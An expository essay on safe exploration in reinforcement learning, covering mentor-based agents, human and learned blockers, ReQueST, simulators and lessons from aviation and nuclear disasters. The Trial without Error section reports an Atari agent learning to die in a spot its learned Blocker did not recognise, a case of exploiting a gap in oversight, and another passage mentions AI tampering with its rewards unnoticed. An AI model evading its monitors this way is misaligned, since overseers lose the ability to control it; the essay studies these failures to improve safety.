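An agent doesn't have to encounter a danger in the real world first if it can learn about it in another way. Kosoy argues in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that for any task a person can already do, somebody knows how to avoid the traps, and the difficulty is getting that knowledge into the algorithm. Experts often can't state what they know as exact rules, so Kosoy would let the agent ask a person for help as it works. Other researchers have a person block dangerous actions, or let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator.

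How often the agent asks for help also matters. An agent that asks a safe mentor at every step is as safe as the mentor, but the mentor then has to choose every action.

### Deferring when there is a lot to learn

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, never experiments on its own initiative. At each step, it either takes the action it currently believes is best or lets a mentor choose. The mentor may be mediocre at the task but must be trusted to avoid whatever danger the designers fear, so an agent that flies should have a pilot as its mentor.

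Mentee has beliefs about how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. Before each step, it calculates its expected information gain, which is how much it expects those beliefs to change if it watches the mentor for the next m steps. The gain shrinks with experience. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with some unknown probability and otherwise 0, and the agent at first considers every probability equally likely. The first trial yields about 0.28 bits of information on average. After five successes and five failures, another trial yields about 0.06 bits, and after fifty of each, about 0.007.

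The probability that Mentee defers is

β = Σₘ Σₖ [1 / (m²(m + 1))] · min{ 1, (η/m)·V(m, k) },

where m takes the values 1, 2, 3, … and k runs from 0 to m − 1. V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from watching the mentor for m steps, and η is a constant that the designers choose. The older estimates keep β up for long enough that the mentor has a chance to complete a whole demonstration. The weights add up to 1, so β can't exceed 1.

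Cohen and colleagues prove that β falls to zero with probability 1. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. For example, if it assigns equal probability to 1,024 combinations of environment and mentor, it has only 10 bits to learn. If β kept returning to some fixed level above zero, Mentee would keep gaining information, and the total would eventually exceed the uncertainty it started with.

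Mentee's expected reward provably matches or exceeds the mentor's eventually, provided that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers and that the distant future counts for little. As β falls, Mentee's predictions become accurate for both the mentor's policy and its own, so if its own were consistently worse, it would learn this and change its policy.

They tested Mentee in the grid of 100 cells where the asymptotically optimal agents had explored until they fell into traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. Averaged over 20 runs, it earned more than the other agents and more than its mentor, which found rewards only by chance.

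The guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current position, so an agent already in a trap still satisfies the guarantee. Only the exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may wrongly expect a good result from something the mentor never did, and Cohen and colleagues accept that trying it could destroy the agent.

### Taking only actions that the advisor might take

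Kosoy's agent has a safeguard against that mistake. Its advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must have at least a small probability, ε, of taking the best long-term action in every state. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the first version of the theory was stricter and required the optimal action to be the advisor's most likely choice.

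The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and starts to follow the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If so, the agent delegates the choice to the advisor.

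Suppose the agent wants to turn left. Two of its three remaining hypotheses imply that the advisor sometimes turns left here, but the third implies that left leads into a trap and the advisor never turns left. The agent therefore delegates the move to the advisor. If the advisor turns left, the third hypothesis is false, and the agent can turn left by itself from then on.

The agent plans roughly H = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, where γ is the discount factor. Up to constant factors, its total regret is at most H^(3/4), and it delegates about H^(1/4) times. If H increases 16-fold, the limit on regret increases 8-fold and the number of delegations only doubles. Regret here is relative to the best possible policy, so the agent can end up far better than an advisor who rarely acts optimally.

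The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. It may drop the true one, so a small risk of entering a trap remains. The requirements for an advisor are strict enough to exclude a surgeon who makes a fatal error once in 10,000 operations. Kosoy's proof covers only finite numbers of states and hypotheses, and multiplying the number of hypotheses by ten makes both limits more than 30 times as large.

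### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* drops the list of hypotheses. In this model, where each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, the agent observes a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows what to do. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's:

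R = ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, agent's action).

The agent never observes the payoffs μ, because the real world shows only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. All its information comes from the mentor's answers.

To use an answer more than once, the agent needs a link between situations. Plaut and colleagues call theirs local generalization. Write π(x) for the mentor's action in situation x. Then for any two situations x and x′,

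|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Advice the mentor gave in a similar situation is almost as good as fresh advice. If L = 0.1 and the situations are 0.02 apart, reusing the old advice adds at most 0.002 to the risk. Unlike SafeOpt, the agent doesn't need to know L, but its guarantee is weaker when L is large.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks the mentor too rarely is in serious danger. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous. Which one is safe varies independently from section to section, and the mentor always knows which it is. With L = 1, the wrong action can carry a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section. The risk falls to zero at the edges, so it averages 1 in 40,000.

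Over a million steps, an agent that asks only 1,000 questions gets no advice for at least 9,000 of the sections. In those sections it has to guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time, so it takes about 450,000 slightly dangerous steps. Its chance of surviving them all is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have survived. Plaut and colleagues prove the general result with a similar construction. If the share of steps on which an agent asks for help shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, then in the worst case its probability of causing a catastrophe approaches 1, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

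This example works because the mentor's policy has no pattern. The agent does better if it knows that the policy belongs to a simple enough class. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, which, for two actions, is the largest number of situations in which the class allows every possible combination of actions. Rules of the form "brake if the car ahead is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for a distant car but not for a near one. The mentor in the example could follow any of 2^10,000 policies, which form a class with a VC dimension of 10,000.

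Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for policy classes with a finite VC dimension, provided that situations don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. (If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition, the situations may come in any order.) The agent assigns weights to a finite set of policies that approximates the class, and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step, it first decides at random whether to ask the mentor. If it doesn't ask, it draws a policy by weight and takes the recommended action only if the mentor has already shown it that action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise, it asks for help.

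The designers set "close enough" according to the planned length of the run, T. When one number describes each situation, it means within 0.0001 for a run of a million steps and within 0.000001 for a billion. With n numbers per situation, regret, the added risk over the whole run, grows no faster than T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, and the number of questions no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × log T. Regret and the share of steps with questions therefore both shrink to zero as T grows. With n = 1 and a million steps, the powers of T alone give an added risk of 1% and questions on 10% of steps. The logarithm multiplies each by about 14, and the limits also include unknown constants, so an actual agent might need a much longer run before the limits were informative.

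The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe during the run and the agent's regret is 0.5%, the agent's chance is 1.5%. Plaut and colleagues think designers should perhaps give up the application if they can't find a mentor who is almost always safe.

### When the agent also has to do its job

In that model, the agent aims only to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues extend it to include rewards and irreversible moves in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The agent and the mentor now start from the same state and act separately, and regret is the difference between their total rewards. If the mentor enters Heaven and the agent enters Hell, the agent's regret grows by one point per step.

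They prove that an algorithm which avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Let R be the total probability that the agent ends up somewhere the mentor would not have gone. In the worst case, the agent then loses a point on each of the T steps, so its expected loss is roughly T·R. The average loss per step is therefore roughly R, which shrinks as T grows. Unlike Kosoy's result, this one allows infinitely many states. In a finite world, an agent that runs for long enough can ask about every state, but a real robot rarely sees exactly the same state twice.

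The algorithm's weakness is how much help it needs. Over T steps, with n numbers describing each state, its regret and the number of questions it asks both grow about as fast as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent running for a million steps would ask questions on 3% of them if n is 1, 53% if n is 10 and 93% if n is 100. If n is 10, the run would have to last 10²² steps before the share fell to 10%. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that a set of examples collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

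The agent must also measure perfectly how far the current state is from those it has asked the mentor about. On an X-ray, a 3.1 mm spot is usually about as worrying as a 3 mm one. But if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the two are not similar in the sense the proof needs, and an agent that treats them as similar will not ask. No existing method recognises unfamiliar situations perfectly, so the agent may fail to ask when it most needs help.

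### A person who blocks dangerous actions

The mentors in these theorems answer at once and never get tired. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured how much work a real person would have to do. One of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game for the first 4.5 hours of training. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the overseer substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions, and it supervised the agent at full speed for the next 12 to 24 hours.

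An agent's death in an Atari game does no real harm, so Saunders and colleagues had to define what would count as a catastrophe. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
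| Road Runner | The agent dies on Level 1 | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

In Road Runner, the agent could gain points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated part of Level 1, where it scored more than on Level 2. The first version of the Blocker initially prevented this, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked different from the Blocker's training examples, and the Blocker did not intervene. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled examples and retrained the Blocker. This cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

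The Blocker has to stay active even after the agent has learned to avoid catastrophes. In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes, because it periodically forgot how bad the forbidden zone was as it continued learning. Another agent that received large penalties but was not blocked never entirely stopped causing catastrophes.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how long the overseer has to watch:

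time = time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each frame and saw 120 attempted catastrophes in a little over four hours. It took so little time because the untrained agent attempted one about every 166 frames. If the agent had already been careful and made only one attempt in 100,000 frames, seeing 120 would have taken about 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimate was at least a year.

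These numbers are from 2017. The Road Runner Blocker had only two hidden layers of 20 units each, and a modern network would probably make fewer mistakes and need fewer examples. But an agent that gains from a forbidden action will still search, in effect, for a version of it that the Blocker doesn't recognise. The catastrophes were also easy to prevent, because the overseer could step in at the last moment. Some accidents have to be prevented earlier, such as when a driver is about to enter a bend far too fast.

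More recent work has moved to real robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several systems in which people guide a learning robot. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases this decision on how new and how risky the situation is. HIL-SERL stores the human corrections and trains on them alongside the robot's own experience. In most of these systems, a person still has to watch the robot, choose when to step in and make the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives those three jobs to a second learning agent but keeps a person ready to take over. This saves human time, but the second agent is still learning while it supervises, so the person is needed to catch the mistakes it makes.

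### Judging behaviour that never happened

A person who oversees a real agent has to react before the damage is done. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method that removes this time pressure by having people judge imagined behaviour. The system uses a dynamics model, a neural network that predicts what each action will do, to invent four kinds of behaviour sequence. Some should earn a high reward according to the system's current estimate, which exposes cases where the estimate is too high. Others should earn a very low reward, so they often include accidents. The third kind are sequences the system is unsure how to judge, and the fourth are unlike any it has seen. A user rates them all, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. The agent acts in the real environment only after this training.

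In a navigation test, the agent trained in one corner of a square and was then tested from the opposite corner, near a trap. Agents that learned by acting found the goal quickly during training and never discovered the trap. With other methods, the agent crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of test runs. With ReQueST, it crashed in 0% of runs but reached the goal in only about 60% to 80%. The users in these experiments were computer programs, and the environments were simple.

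*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with real people. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors first spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, and the dynamics model learned from their recordings. A contractor then spent 10 hours watching clips generated by the model and drawing a curve for each to show how good or bad every moment was. To act, the agent simulated 128 random sequences of 100 steps, chose the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out its first 50 actions and planned again.

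An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to collect all three apples but fell off the edge more than 900 times first. The ReQueST agent collected two on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls. All of those falls were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and retrained the models, the final agent was about as safe as before. It could learn to stay away from the edge from recordings without falls because the contractors gave low ratings to moments when the agent came close.

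This works only if there is some warning of danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot that holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. Nothing looks wrong until the robot opens its gripper. They suggest practising with plastic cups, hoping the model will apply what it learns to porcelain. They also doubt that the method would suit helicopter aerobatics, because someone would have to demonstrate each manoeuvre and few people can fly them.

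### What a simulator leaves out

ReQueST's dynamics model is a simulator that learns from recordings. Engineers also write simulators by hand. In both kinds, an agent can fail thousands of times without harming anyone, so it can safely discover the dangers that the simulator represents correctly. It still encounters all other dangers for the first time in the real world.

The agent may even learn to rely on the simulator's mistakes. Suppose a delivery robot can stop within 1 metre in a simulator where every floor is dry. Braking early makes trips take longer, so it learns to brake 1.1 metres from anyone in its way, and it completes a million simulated trips without a collision. On a wet floor it needs 1.4 metres to stop, so it will hit the first person who doesn't step aside. The million trips put no limit on this risk, because none of them took place on a wet floor. A more accurate simulator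 would fix the problem only if its designers thought to include wet floors.

Kosoy intended the theory of delegation for machines such as spaceships and tasks such as surgery and rescue, and assumed that no simulation reflects all the intricacies of the physical world. People are especially hard to simulate because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, a simulator would have to predict how they change their strategies in response to the agent. Saunders and colleagues add that safety matters most in tasks involving people. In their paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations once it leaves the laboratory. They give no figures for how often this happens or how much harm it does, and both surely differ between a warehouse robot and an agent that can go anywhere. Even so, their argument suggests that an agent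 trained in a simulator should still be able to ask for help.

### Whether the risk has gone or only moved

In the three-dimensional arena, the contractors fell instead of the agent. Nobody was hurt, because the arena was a simulation. On a real cliff, ReQueST would have kept hundreds of robots from being wrecked but injured a smaller number of people, which is worse. Rahtz and colleagues reply that the contractors had no particular reason to be careful and would probably have fallen less with better incentives. They add that designers could record people who are already doing the task, so that training the agent adds no accidents to any they might have anyway. Recording works well for driving or loading a dishwasher, but not at all for tasks that nobody does yet.

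A mentor who blocks an agent's risky actions has to recognise them, while one who only demonstrates can be a safe guide without understanding the danger. A householder may never have mixed bleach with ammonia and may not know that the fumes are poisonous. An agent that copies this householder won't mix them either, but if an agent proposes mixing the two to make a stronger cleaner, the householder may see no reason to block it. Cohen and colleagues think blocking is the better method where the mentor can recognise risky actions, because it interferes less with a capable agent. They doubt that a mentor can always recognise them in complex environments. Rahtz and colleagues expect the same difficulty if future AI systems find ways to tamper with their own rewards that people can't recognise.

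Copying also has a drawback. Kosoy's agent can combine the advisor's actions into a better policy, but it deliberately avoids any action it believes the advisor would never take. Mentee may go beyond what it has seen, but the mentor no longer protects it when it does. An agent can therefore leave its mentor to discover all the new dangers, or it can discover some itself and accept the risk.

A mentor also has to be available and fast enough. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person needs at least about 0.1 seconds to judge a frame, which rules out faster tasks that can't be slowed down. A doctor helping to plan a medical treatment can spend an hour on a difficult question, but the hospital can afford only so many questions. If a mentor answers in time, the agent's risk can come close to the mentor's own. That risk may be very low, though some of the mentor's knowledge may come from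 other people's accidents.

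## Whether some dangers can be discovered only through disaster

A mentor can warn an agent only about dangers that somebody already knows, and people learned about many of those from accidents. In 1954, two de Havilland Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke apart in the air within four months of each other. Stress had concentrated at the corners of their square windows and cracked the metal. Pressure tests had not revealed the weakness. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) reports that airliners have had oval windows ever since.

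People have learned about some dangers from disasters. A stronger, practical claim is that, with the knowledge, time and money they had, they could not have learned about those dangers any other way. The strongest claim is that no other way existed even in principle. The Comet crashes don't support the strongest claim, because investigators later made a Comet's cabin fail by repeatedly pressurizing it in a tank of water, and no law of nature prevented anyone from doing so before the crashes. The practical claim is harder to judge, because it depends on whether anyone had a reason to run that test.

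If the strongest claim were true, even a perfectly careful agent would sometimes have to choose between causing a disaster and remaining unaware of a danger. Even if only the weaker, practical claim is true, robot owners have reason to worry.

### The case against "trial without error"

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people who try to prevent every error also prevent themselves from learning. He argued this in April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in a letter to *American Scientist* titled *Trial Without Error*. Wildavsky used the phrase to describe a mistake, but Saunders and colleagues later used it as the title of their paper on blocking dangerous actions.

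Wildavsky argued that people can do nothing new if they must guarantee against error before every trial, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable. They become safer as people use them and correct the faults, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected. Refusing a new technology also carries risks, because people then go without its benefits or rely on something that may be worse.

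Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing harm, from resilience, the capacity to recover from harm and learn from it. He usually preferred resilience, but in the letter he would still guard in advance against the most likely and most dangerous evils. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

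Wildavsky developed the theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988). According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of that book and others, he wanted society to sample the unknown "in small doses" so that it keeps its ability to cope with surprises. One of his principles is that the stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks. For example, a market stays healthy because individual firms can fail. He preferred anticipation only where people can predict a danger and know what to do about it.

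This leaves a gap for dangers that are both unforeseen and irreparable. Taking small doses helps only if the danger can be divided into them, as when a chemist tries one drop of an unknown liquid. An agent can't test a fall off a cliff this way. The rule about parts and wholes may suit someone who owns a thousand robots and can lose a few, but it doesn't help an agent that is the only one of its kind.

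Short also objects that Wildavsky relies too heavily on experience. Scientists discovered many hazards by studying and monitoring what people were already doing, and Short credits much of the improvement in health and safety to these discoveries. Katzman's (1988) review of *Searching for Safety* is more sympathetic. He thinks anticipation works well for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, but is difficult or impossible for unfamiliar ones. For those, money may be better spent on a general ability to respond to emergencies. An exploring agent is usually in unfamiliar situations, so Katzman's advice helps only if the agent can survive the emergency.

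### How Flight 243 came apart

Downer argues that some accidents are unavoidable however carefully engineers work. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet. The accident killed a flight attendant and injured 65 people, but the pilots landed the plane.

Engineers had good reasons to think this could not happen. They believed fatigue cracks grew slowly, so routine inspections would find them in time. Metal straps divided the skin into ten-inch squares, and if inspectors missed a crack, the tear was supposed to stop at the straps and let the air out through a small flap. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches. Engineers expected the worst tears to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and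 the holes stayed within the limit. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, and found no major cracks.

The aircraft that failed differed from the one in the laboratory. It dated from 1969, flew in warm, salty air and had flaws in the bonding between its metal sheets. Salt water got into the gaps, corroded the metal and put extra stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around a whole row of rivet holes, then suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches, which the straps did not stop.

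The tests could not have revealed this, because they relied on the same beliefs as the design. Engineers thought that metal fatigue depended on the number of flights, so they tested for that and left out age, salt and bad bonding. Downer calls the result an "epistemic accident", meaning one caused by a false assumption that people had good reasons to hold. He contrasts it with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which several trivial faults combine in a way nobody could foresee, as stuck valves and misleading lights did at Three Mile Island. That combination will probably never recur, whereas an epistemic accident is likely to happen again until someone finds the false assumption, which engineers can then correct.

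*On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) explains why better testing can't completely remove the problem. A test is useful only if it resembles the real world in every way that matters. But there is no limit to what might matter, and testers can control only a few things. They have to choose those using a theory, which may also be wrong.

It is debatable whether the Flight 243 accident was unforeseeable. The official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme. Aloha replied that it had followed all the rules, and Downer notes that it received few sanctions, if any. Engineers already knew that some early 737s had flaws that made the skin crack. Downer says that an ideal test programme would have run for decades, with hundreds or thousands of aircraft in every combination of climate and manufacturing fault. Such a programme could have found the danger, so a disaster was not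 the only possible way to discover it. But no company could afford to run one, which supports the claim that, in practice, some dangers are discovered only through disaster.

Downer's general argument has the same limit. It shows that any feasible set of tests may miss some danger, but not that some danger would escape every possible set of tests. In one of his own examples, a German company in the 1990s altered a common soil bacterium to turn plant waste into alcohol. The usual safety tests used sterile soil. Researchers in Oregon instead put the bacterium into living soil with wheat plants, and the plants died within two weeks. Scientists still disagree about how much damage it could have done in the wild, and the lead researcher conceded that her fears went beyond what she had observed. But the Oregon team found a danger that the standard tests would have missed, and the experiment harmed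 only potted wheat.

### Why aviation's record is hard to copy

Commercial flights had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, or about one for every million miles flown. Downer (2017) calculates in *Book Review* that at that rate there would now be more than 7,000 a year. The improvement since 1929 may seem to show that engineers can make any machine safe if they try hard enough.

Downer (2017) disagrees in *The Aviation Paradox*. American regulators require each critical system in an airliner to run for a billion hours, on average, before it fails. A single system would have to run for over 114,000 years to demonstrate this, and even a thousand running side by side would need 114 years. Engineers therefore test the parts separately and multiply their failure probabilities. If each of two independent parts fails with probability 1 in 10,000, both fail together with probability 1 in 100 million. But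 this calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, and they may not. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so a bird that hits one engine makes it more likely that another will hit the second.

Downer argues that airliners are reliable because manufacturers change their designs very slowly and study every failure. Each new model resembles the last, so the old model's record and the lessons from its crashes apply to the new one. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, broke with this practice. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a far worse rate than that of ordinary jets. It had no fatal crashes for most of its career, but by the rule of three, even 50,000 flights without one would have shown only that its fatal crash rate was below about one in 17,000.

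Downer argues that nuclear reactors can't follow the same path because they are too few and too different from one another. Only about 400 were running before the Fukushima accident in 2011, and lessons from one design often don't apply to another. His argument rests on this lack of relevant experience, not on the scale of a meltdown. But if even one failure is intolerable, engineers can't gain the missing experience, because it would have to come from the failures they are trying to prevent.

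Past experience is also a less reliable guide to the safety of an agent that keeps learning, because its behaviour keeps changing. Airlines accumulate useful experience because the aircraft stay much the same. A robot's first million safe trips are weaker evidence about the next million if it has since learned a new way to cross the road.

Many accidents have nothing to do with the limits of knowledge. A panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, and early reports suggested that someone had left out the bolts. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treats this as an ordinary mistake that good procedures should prevent. Anyone who calls a disaster unforeseeable should therefore first rule out mistakes of this kind.

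### Accidents that almost happened

Airlines no longer have enough crashes to learn from, so they study near misses. In *Analyzing Near-Miss Events*, Macrae (2007) looked at how 26 safety investigators do this at five airlines and two national agencies, and spent about 400 hours watching investigators work at one large airline. Pilots and engineers there file about 8,000 reports a year, covering any mishap that might affect safety. Predicting how often each kind of mishap would end in a crash is very difficult, because nothing serious has happened and several defences usually remain. The investigators instead ask which defences were still in reserve and whether these could have stopped the problem from getting worse.

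A simple model shows how much people can learn from such reports. Suppose a flight crashes only if all four of its safeguards fail, and each fails independently on 1% of flights. The table gives the expected number of each kind of event in a million flights.

| Safeguards that fail | Expected events in a million flights |
|---|---|
| Two | 588 |
| Three | 4 |
| Four (a crash) | 0.01 |

The airline would wait an average of 100 million flights for a crash, but it would get hundreds of warnings in the first million. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* also notes that near misses happen often enough for statistical analysis when accidents are too rare. It adds that many reports only remind an organisation of hazards it already understands.

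The model works because an accident requires several safeguards to fail, and because somebody notices when one does. Some near misses are obvious, as when a jumbo jet cleared a hotel near Heathrow by a few feet in 1989. But Downer points out that a controller who almost confuses two call signs may come close to disaster without realising it. If a single hidden cause can defeat all four safeguards at once, there may be no partial failures to report.

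Another group of researchers studied organisations for which learning from disasters would be too dangerous. *Organizing for Reliability* describes their interest in groups for which "the first error was the last trial". They chose cases such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where serious accidents were rare despite the hazards. These high-reliability organisations, as the researchers called them, had skilled staff, stable procedures and a habit of looking for small signs of trouble.

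*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that both these researchers and Perrow classified systems too loosely. Perrow expected frequent accidents in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, including aircraft and nuclear weapons. Yet airliners rarely crash, and nobody had ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident. Air traffic control, meanwhile, is more forgiving than it looks, because its designers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it does harm. The aircraft carriers were also operating in peacetime, when pilots could delay or divert a landing.

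This research is good evidence that people can do dangerous work for years without a disaster. It is weaker evidence about exploration, because controllers and carrier crews mostly repeat familiar operations. They have also arranged the work so that they can recover from most errors. Designers can imitate this, or the precautions of divers and mountaineers, only if they already know roughly what can go wrong.

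### A danger that physicists ruled out by calculation

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of scientists examining a possible catastrophe before anyone could observe it. In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if a bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy. That energy would heat the surrounding air and cause more nuclei to fuse, and the reaction could spread across the planet.

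Such a fire can spread only if the hot region gains energy from fusion faster than it radiates it away. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it could not, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report the following year. They deliberately assumed very high reaction rates and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. But they called for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

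If the calculation is right, the physicists learned that the atmosphere was safe without having to burn any of it. They relied on laws they had tested in experiments that could do little damage. This refutes the idea that only experience can settle whether an unprecedented action is deadly.

A later calculation was wrong. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Both predictions came from leading experts in nuclear physics, who had no sign beforehand that the second was wrong. People can therefore learn about a danger from theory instead of from a disaster, but they accept the chance that the theory has left something out.

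### An agent with no warning

Testing the strongest claim requires a danger that gives no warning. The choice between Heaven and Hell was one example. A simpler one is a single untried action that leads to something valuable in the good world and destroys the agent in the bad world. Everything else the agent can observe, including theoretical predictions and witness reports, is equally probable in both worlds.

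Let q be the probability that the agent initially gives to the bad world, and let D be everything it has observed without taking the action. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, gives

P(bad | D) / P(good | D) = [q / (1 − q)] × [P(D | bad) / P(D | good)] = q / (1 − q).

The second bracket equals 1 because D is equally probable in both worlds, so the agent's belief never changes.

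Let p be the probability that the agent ever takes the action. Until then, it sees the same things in both worlds, so p must be the same in both. In the bad world the agent is destroyed with probability p, and in the good world it misses the benefit with probability 1 − p. These two probabilities add up to 1 whatever method the agent uses, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount. With p = 0.1, for example, the agent has a 10% chance of destruction in the bad world and a 90% chance of missing the benefit in the good one.

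If the action's benefit is worth G and destruction is a loss of C, the agent gains on average from taking the action only when q, the probability of destruction, is less than G / (G + C). If destruction is 999 times as bad as the benefit is good, q has to be below 0.1%. No safe experiment can show whether it is, so the agent's choice depends entirely on its prior.

Each way to avoid this result adds an assumption. Most make the two worlds differ in something the agent can safely observe, and the last two change who bears the harm or whether it lasts.

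| Way out | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Measure nearby states | Safety changes gradually, within a known limit | The harm begins abruptly |
| Calculate the result | A theory tested elsewhere also holds here | The theory omits something, as with Castle Bravo |
| Ask a mentor | Somebody trustworthy knows about the danger | Nobody has met it before |
| Study near misses | The danger has milder stages that people notice | The harm comes all at once |
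| Send a scout | One loss is acceptable, and the others find out what happened | The harm spreads, or the scout vanishes without trace |
| Repair the damage | The agent can always recover | The action leads into a trap |

Regularity assumptions, which safe-set methods use, belong in the first row. A simulator belongs in the second, because it is a theory written as a program. Aviation has relied partly on scouts, and its passengers have been among them. Downer writes that if Flight 243 had disappeared over the ocean, other aircraft would surely have failed in the same way.

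Suppose a company owns 1,000 robots and thinks there is a 10% chance that an action would destroy every robot that takes it. If all of them take the action at once, the company has a 10% chance of losing the whole fleet, but if one robot goes first while the others wait, it has the same chance of losing only that robot. One trial is less informative when the danger is partly a matter of luck. If the action destroys one robot in 500, the first robot will probably return unharmed and give the company false confidence.

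The strongest claim is true for an agent that can use none of these alternatives, because the example excludes them by definition. It is much harder to show that any real danger is like this, since investigators usually find some clue after a disaster that somebody might have noticed, such as the cracks along the rivets. But the agent can't tell in advance which untried actions are deadly, so it can avoid them all only by limiting itself to actions it can certify as safe, as safe-set methods do.

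### Whether preventing small failures makes large ones worse

In their paper *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present a more extreme form of Wildavsky's preference for small errors. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her makes the fall worse.

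They then apply the same reasoning to AI. The argument has four assumptions: a safety failure is certain, the outcome will probably be worse the more powerful AI is when it first fails, safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful, and people should not do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle about which assumption to reject, though they find the argument surprisingly hard to defeat. They define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, so the early failures they have in mind are small only compared with later ones.

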